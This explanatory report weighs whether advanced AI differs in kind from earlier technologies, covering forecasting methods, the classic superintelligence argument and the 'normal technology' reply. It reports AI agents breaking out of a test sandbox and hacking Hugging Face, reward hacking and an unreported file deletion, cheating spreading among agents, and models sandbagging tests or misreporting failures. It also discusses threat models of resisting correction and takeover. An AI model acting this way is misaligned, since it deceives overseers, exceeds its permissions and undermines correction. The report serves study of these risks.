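# Whether advanced AI is a challenge unlike any earlier technology, and why its course is hard to predict

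## What is being claimed, and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that used to require human thought, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. Many of the people who build these systems regard them as dangerous. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus for its planned public share offering, that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, which will spread slowly, as electricity did. Other critics point out that people have wrongly predicted technological catastrophe many times before.

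The dispute often runs three claims together:

- AI differs in kind from earlier technologies.
- AI is the greatest challenge humanity faces.
- Advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case in 2014 that advanced AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. The case rests on the power that general intelligence gives. A plough or a steam engine does one sort of job, whereas humans used general intelligence to invent both, and to settle deserts, tundra and oceanic islands with bodies that evolved on the African savannah. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities, and no earlier machine had one.

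Even if AI is new in kind, it may not be the greatest challenge humanity faces. Anaesthesia was new in kind when surgeons took it up in the 1840s, and it did not threaten civilisation. AI could still arrive slowly enough, or be easy enough to direct, that nuclear war deserves more concern.

The greatest challenge does not have to end badly, either. A 5% chance of human extinction means an expected loss of about 400 million of the eight billion people now alive, several times the toll of the Second World War, but humanity would still have a 95% chance of surviving. In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Someone who puts that chance near 10% can consider AI the most serious problem in the world and still expect humanity to survive to 2036.

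Even if AI is an ordinary technology, it can do terrible harm if it helps somebody make a dangerous virus. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. So an argument that AI is ordinary does not by itself show that it is safe. Similarly, a list of failed doomsday predictions bears on how likely a catastrophe is but has little bearing on whether AI is new in kind.

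Experts disagree sharply about the risk of catastrophe. Much of their disagreement concerns "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others dismiss them. The two groups disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

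### How developers make AI systems, and what the systems can do

A programmer who writes tax software decides every rule in it and can find the line that produced a wrong answer. Developers of current AI systems instead build a network of simple units in layers, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. They train the network on examples, typically text with the next word hidden. When it predicts the wrong word, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right one slightly more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage of training that covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the network, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct.

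Nobody writes the rules that an AI system learns in training. They are spread across its weights, and its developers can neither fully predict nor fully control the resulting behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so learning to go to that place looked the same as learning to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

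An AI agent is a trained model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's files, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A chatbot asked about a delayed parcel writes a reply, whereas an agent can look up the order and fill in the refund form. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists tasks for its GPT-6 Astra that include filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software.

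As of December 2026, these systems are extraordinarily good at some things and mediocre at others. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

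Office work has turned out harder to automate than that contrast suggests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models regular tasks from their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and every task would have gone back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgment. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the top two models' successors and four other models, and found that none met the standard for an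 employee.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how fast such figures change. Human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects, from architecture to animation, with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, reached 15.8%, about six times the earlier share, though it still fell short of the professional on most projects.

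### Four terms

Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged", and it complicates the most common term in the debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, but people differ on which humans and which tasks count. For Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the system must be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard. To measure AI systems against it, they divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

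Other researchers think the whole exercise is misconceived. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is itself not general, so comparing a system with humans cannot measure its generality, and proposes measuring how fast it learns new tasks instead. The business professor Ethan Mollick has called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether AGI has arrived, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

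Superintelligence is a higher standard. It means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. A system that proves a famous theorem does not meet this standard by that proof alone, because the proof is superhuman work in only one domain.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone lived. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover from it.

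A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy and enables many further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. The term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI", which refers to systems that can perform many different tasks. Economists were using "general-purpose technology" long before such systems existed, and applying the term to AI already compares AI with earlier technologies.

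### Three kinds of unpredictability

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that it is hard to predict when an ability will arrive, what a particular system can do, or how society will use AI. The evidence for each claim is different.

Dates are hard to forecast even though some trends are remarkably regular. When developers use ten times as much computing power in training, overall performance tends to improve by a predictable amount, and a February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues notes that this pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. But the pattern concerns technical scores and can't be used to predict when a specific skill will appear. The same report listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later. For 2030, the report sets out four scenarios from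 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Systems would still need detailed prompting and review if progress stalls, and would match or surpass people at cognitive work if it accelerates. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible.

After building a system, developers still have to find out what it can do, and their tests can overstate or understate its abilities. A model may score too high because it saw the questions during training. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Results also change with the wording of a request, so it is difficult to show with confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

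How people use an AI ability depends as much on institutions as on the technology. Software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. In medicine, Bengio and colleagues report, systems that diagnose as well as doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulators to approve them and hospitals to integrate them. There may also be a quality threshold. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI work at 65% of the required standard saves an employer little, because a person must check and correct it, and that the economic effect will grow as more tasks reach the full standard. Epoch AI had already handed one such task, making basic charts, over to AI. If Hong and colleagues are right, a long period of modest economic effects is weak evidence about later effects.

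Even a good forecast of test scores is therefore not a forecast of employment or of who will misuse a system. Unpredictability is a reason to doubt both confident reassurance and confident predictions of doom. It also leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

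### The inside view and the outside view

Much of the argument about AI is over whether the outside view, a standard way to forecast something one does not fully understand, applies to it. The outside view predicts from the record of similar past cases, while the inside view predicts from the details of the case itself. Suppose a family wants to know how long an extension to their house will take. They can take the inside view and add up the steps: two weeks for the foundations, five for the walls and roof, and four for wiring, plaster and paint, or eleven weeks in all. Or they can take the outside view and ask the last ten families nearby who built an extension how long it took. Those ten are the reference class, the group of past cases with which they compare their own. If eight of the ten took more than twenty weeks, the base rate of extensions that run past twenty weeks is 80%.

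The outside view has a good record on projects of this sort. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that planners had misjudged costs by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years. Flyvbjerg also describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled when asked that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. According to LessWrong's *Outside view*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning, people become more optimistic as they picture more of a project's details.

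It is hard to find past cases comparable to AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Each of the OECD scenarios has a historical analogue, and the four analogues point to different futures. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Antibiotic discovery had a golden era and then slowed. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved even faster.

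The choice of comparison also affects forecasts of catastrophe. Disaster has rarely followed warnings that a technology would ruin the world, but it has often befallen less intelligent species that encountered humans. Someone who thinks AI is a technology like others will estimate the risk from the record of past warnings, while someone who thinks it differs in kind will consider that record irrelevant. AI could differ in kind without causing a catastrophe, but whether it does differ affects which base rate, if any, a forecaster should start from.

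No experiment can settle this, and the precedents are too few and too unlike one another for statistics. Individual cases are more useful because they show what people predicted, what evidence they had, what happened, and whether anyone's actions changed the outcome. This report covers the classic argument and its main rival, then three cases from AI: the record of forecasts of its progress, abilities that appeared without warning as models grew, and the "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research. The older cases are nuclear weapons, the famines forecast in *The Population Bomb*, the year 2000 computer bug, and self-replicating nanomachines. Critics cite these older cases largely because the predicted disasters did not happen, so the share of false predictions among them cannot be used to estimate how often warnings in general are false.

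## The argument that AI differs in kind, from I. J. Good to the present

The argument that AI differs in kind is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) described ways computers might learn and improve. He expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

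I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea as a short deduction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* does, although most of the later dispute is about it.

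Good was hopeful in 1965. He argued that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and thought it more probable than not that one would exist before 2000. That prediction was wrong, and by 1998, according to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already objected to the idea of a docile machine in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

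Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with the proviso at book length. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system of any intelligence could in principle pursue almost any aim. He also argued that most aims lead to the same intermediate steps. A system making paperclips and one looking for cancer drugs would both do better with more money and more computers, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would therefore resist correction. Bostrom called the problem "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced" (quoted in Oxford Martin School, 2014).

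In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people were worried, but it contains no argument that readers could use to judge whether they were right.

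Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a major restatement of the argument, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and think ten times as fast as everyone else. He does not think that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and he considers humanity's odds good. But he sees existential danger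 in the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability". Because Anthropic sells AI, Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that it is powerful, but little in their believing that it is dangerous.

Taken together, these texts rest on seven premises. Some are much better supported than others.

### 1. Human power over nature rests on intelligence

Bostrom sometimes compares people with gorillas, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Both are primates, and the difference in their fortunes has little to do with muscles or teeth.

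The anthropologist Joseph Henrich objects that individual intelligence explains rather little of human power. People had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city. Their power grew as knowledge accumulated over generations, and clever people who lack the right knowledge can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in central Australia beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived on local fish and plants. The cleverest people also don't usually end up running countries.

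Defenders of the premise can answer that accumulated knowledge favours machines, because a language model starts with much of what humanity has written down and many copies of it can work together. But they then concede that power depends on knowledge and cooperation as well as intelligence, which implies that a single brilliant machine with no access to anything would not be very powerful.

AI systems also lack bodies, which Amodei considers the best counterargument to the idea that they could take over the world. He replies that they could seize existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or design new ones. They might not even need robots, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. Intelligence cannot speed up everything, including the growth of cells, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a superintelligence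 would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. But humans gained power over gorillas without being omnipotent, so a superintelligence might be able to gain power over humans in the same way.

### 2. Machines can exceed human intelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case that one is possible is indirect. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and engineers face neither limit. Machines already play Go better than any human.

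Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Outperforming people only in single fields does not meet this definition.

Genewein and colleagues think such a system may be within reach because "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them rises about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

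More computing power might still not be enough. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, argues that people think in abstractions because a brain processes far more than it can take in or put out, so they must compress the world into simple models to plan and communicate. Machines exchange data so fast that they may not need such models and may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human writing seems to give AI systems some ability to reason with human abstractions, but are unsure whether it gives them enough.

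On balance, they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They also accept that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. The premise is therefore strong as a claim about what is possible, but much weaker as a prediction of when it will happen.

### 3. Machines can act on goals of their own

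A chess program has a goal in this sense if it keeps adjusting its moves to reach checkmate, whatever its opponent does. Such a goal requires neither desire nor consciousness. The worry is that AI systems will acquire goals that nobody intended. As Amodei summarises the usual argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and power and resources help with nearly all of them. The model may therefore learn to seek power in general, and keep doing so outside training.

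Some people find this absurd. They argue that nobody expects a robot vacuum cleaner to murder its owner, because such an impulse would have nowhere to come from, and that the same is true of AI models, which developers train to do what people ask. Amodei answers that models have already shown deception, blackmail and many other behaviors that nobody asked for.

But Amodei criticizes the usual argument for a different reason: it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find that models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training seems mostly to select among these characters. A model with a roughly human character might have no more interest in ruling the world than most humans do.

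However, AI systems can do harm without having power as a lasting goal. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Breaking out was a useful step towards a high score, so the incident is a small-scale example of the pattern Bostrom predicted.

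That is still far from a system that pursues its own aim for months. Amodei's more moderate version of the premise partly explains how one could lead to the other. On this view, models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be persistent, more so as developers train models for longer tasks, and some of the persistent ones will be destructive. The argument doesn't depend on predicting which particular scenario will occur.

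### 4. AI systems are general, fast and copyable

A company that has trained one AI model can copy it along with everything it has learned, while every new surgeon has to start from the beginning and train for more than a decade. Genewein and colleagues add that engineers can pause an AI system and resume it later, move it to a better computer, and pool what thousands of copies have experienced. Biological brains have no equivalent of these advantages, all of which grow as computers improve.

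Amodei expects that the computers that train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the lower speed, a million copies would do ten million years of human thinking in a year. The cost of running them is falling, and Genewein and colleagues use a fourfold fall each year as a conservative figure. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

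Large organisations are an obvious precedent. A multinational company has more knowledge than any individual, operates around the clock, and acts in hundreds of places at once, and humanity has learned to live with such companies. Speed may also help less than you would expect from the figures, because a fast thinker still has to wait for concrete to set and for officials to grant permits. Such delays are central to the view that AI is a normal technology.

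Organisations consist of people, who quarrel, resign and talk to journalists. A dictator depends on thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. Copies of one model might all refuse it or all obey. So AI could remove a check that has limited every human organisation so far. This uniformity could also be a weakness, since all the copies would share any flaw.

### 5. AI systems can help to improve AI systems

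An ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but Good's deduction does not establish how much better. If each generation brought only half the improvement of the one before, progress would soon become negligible. Research tends to get harder once people have made the easy discoveries. Genewein and colleagues think it is very hard to forecast whether the help that AI gives to researchers will outweigh this effect.

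AI already helps to develop AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it was writing much of Anthropic's code, and that it might be only one or two years from building the next generation of AI by itself. Earlier technologies also contributed to their own improvement. Early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, but people did the inventing in both cases. AI would differ from these earlier examples if it took over most of the inventing, even if no intelligence explosion followed.

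### 6. Training does not let developers specify or verify an AI system's goals

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them to survive. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Selection for reproduction had produced people who wanted other things, and this became obvious only when their circumstances changed. The AI system that went to the usual spot after researchers had moved the coin is a small example of the same problem.

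The best-measured example in current systems is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. In one of the 25 scenarios, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

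These figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Faisal notes that the seven lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that a developer can train most of the cheating out of a model, and perhaps that specifying good behaviour is an ordinary engineering problem.

But a good score on one test does not show how a model will behave elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and a developer who tested each agent alone would have missed most of this behaviour. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of agents followed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the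 rest.

Models' own accounts of their cheating are also inconclusive. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. An August 2026 Anthropic study, as reported by InternetUA, also provides some evidence that models that learn to cheat in training go on to more serious misbehaviour.

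So developers do not reliably get the behaviour they want, and they cannot use tests to confirm when they have. But deleting a colleague's file does not amount to hostility to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the stronger claim that a superintelligence's aims would almost certainly leave no room for people, and the cheating results do not establish that.

### 7. A first failure may be irreversible

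Engineers made flying safe largely by studying crashes. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. Bostrom thought that people would get only one chance to build a superintelligence correctly, because an unfriendly one would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

One response is that weaker systems will come before superintelligence and fail in ways that people survive, and that developers will learn from each failure. OpenAI has defended the gradual release of its models on these grounds. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the pattern, because it exposed a weakness while the damage was still limited.

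Yudkowsky and Soares reply that weak systems cannot take over even if they try, so developers can practise only on systems whose failures are survivable. Their methods must then work the first time on a system whose failure would be fatal. They compare the problem with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it is in space. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to. Amodei, who is far more optimistic, agrees that some problems could arise in training and not show up in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

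This disagreement depends largely on how much more capable each new system is than the last. If the gains are small, most of what developers learned from the last system will still apply. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, they may build a system they can't safely get wrong before they have learned much from one they could. Someone who doubts the fifth premise therefore has reason to worry less about the seventh.

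### Why the claim rests on the combination

Most of the properties described in these premises have precedents. The table compares AI as it is in 2026 with four earlier or rival sources of danger. Its entries are simplifications, and reasonable people could dispute some of them.

| Property | Fire | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves a very wide range of purposes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
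| Multiplies cheaply | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, given enough chips |
| Keeps going without human direction | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, on some long tasks |
| Helps people to make better versions of it | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No | Yes |
| Often surprises its makers | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Could cause an existential catastrophe | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if it becomes far more capable |
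| Chooses its own steps towards a goal | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Fire spreads by itself and has countless uses. A pathogen multiplies and can mutate in ways its makers did not foresee. The only property missing from all four is the last, finding its own ways to reach a goal, and it is new only among tools, since horses, employees and armies have it too. The case that AI differs in kind therefore depends on its having all these properties at once.

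A critic could fairly say that any technology looks unique if the list of features is long enough. Electricity is the only thing in the table that people send hundreds of miles along a wire, and nobody thinks this makes it a threat to civilisation. A new combination of features matters only if it defeats the methods people used to control earlier dangers.

There is some reason to think that advanced AI differs in kind from earlier dangers, because a capable enough system could foresee an attempt to stop it, act without an order, and study the countermeasures. A fire cannot foresee that people will put it out with water. Governments limit nuclear weapons partly by guarding uranium and plutonium, and a warhead does nothing until somebody decides to use it. A virus may evolve around a vaccine, but it cannot read the vaccine's design and prepare for it.

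One of the old methods still works to some extent, because training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, which are easier for governments to track than software. It works less well after training, because a thief can copy a finished model as easily as its owner can.

The combination would matter even if the third and sixth premises were false and every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. Amodei still worries about a dictator who owns millions of tireless AI experts, and about a terrorist who gets the use of a few. No earlier tool could give its owner both a plan and the staff to carry it out. Someone can therefore reject everything Yudkowsky and Soares write about alien goals and still conclude that AI is a new kind of technology.

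### Whether AI is the greatest challenge

The best-known attempt to rank the dangers is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. The total for all risks was 1 in 6. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed these figures with Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

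On these figures, AI poses three times the existential risk of engineered pandemics and a hundred times that of nuclear war. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually recovered, so a government that wanted to prevent the most deaths in the next ten years might rank the dangers differently. Ord also allowed for the efforts that people will probably make to reduce each risk, and wrote that the figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

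In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that a new arms race was possible. On pandemics, he noted that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but had also led to faster vaccine development. These changes are far too small to move any of the three risks above AI in Ord's ranking. Even if the risk from nuclear war had grown tenfold since 2020, it would be 1 in 100, a tenth of his figure for AI.

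The evidence behind the numbers varies greatly. Ord can estimate natural risks from the record of about 2,000 centuries that humans have survived them. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million, so the true risk is almost certainly far lower. No such record exists for engineered pandemics or for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that Ord warned readers not to treat any of the estimates as precise or completely objective, and that he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude.

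The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks, part 13* that Ord does not give enough support for the 1 in 30 figure for engineered pandemics, and points to other researchers' estimates that are orders of magnitude lower. This objection applies at least as strongly to the figure for AI, which depends on how likely one finds each of the seven premises, especially the third, sixth and seventh. Readers who find all of them fairly plausible will get something like Ord's 1 in 10. A reader who thinks that developers will learn from small failures in time might say 1 in 10,000, and would then rank AI below engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change even while accepting all of Ord's other numbers.

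## The reply that AI is a normal technology

The main alternative to the argument that runs from Good to Amodei comes from Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, normal technologies that nonetheless changed nearly every part of life. They call AI normal because they expect it to transform the economy over decades rather than years, and think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They describe this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities for it or any other outcome.

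### From invention to everyday use

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI model has no effect on society until people use it, and that several slow steps come first. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, individuals try them, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan set out how to measure each step and what holds it back.

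| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Capable systems are not yet reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
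| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can advance quickly, but they doubt that more research always brings faster progress, since the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. Their argument doesn't depend on that doubt, because they think the later steps would still be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

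Self-driving cars show why a product can take much longer to develop than a method. DeepMind's program AlphaZero needed a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because a mistake on the road, unlike one in a simulated game, can kill someone.

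Benchmarks mostly measure progress in AI methods, so they can make a useful product look closer than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is different from answering exam questions. The legal work that would matter most to automate, such as preparing a court filing, has no single right answer and is hard to test.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He does not think the explanation is some identifiable skill that radiologists have and AI lacks.

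The standard example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long shaft that drove every machine by belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the flow of production, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam had also been slow, coming only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

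These cases are good evidence that a better technology is not enough to raise productivity, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take to raise it. Factory owners had to rebuild their premises, while most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies can now deliver a new AI ability to hundreds of millions of people at once. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people still have to change how they work. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

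### Why they reject "superintelligence"

Bostrom treats intelligence as something machines could have far more of than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence has no clear definition across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Henrich, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools, not to better brains. By that standard, modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are already "superintelligent", and AI is one more tool that adds to their power.

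This changes where one would try to prevent a disaster. For people to lose control, AI systems must become very capable, gain power from that capability, and use the power against human interests. Bostrom and those who followed him mostly assume that a capable enough system will get power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from getting that much power, which they think is easier.

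Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. But every improvement in AI also helps the people using it, so by this comparison they can never fall behind. The comparison is informative only if people add something to what the AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people don't in chess, where a player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They attribute this to the program's speed and expect few important tasks to be similar.

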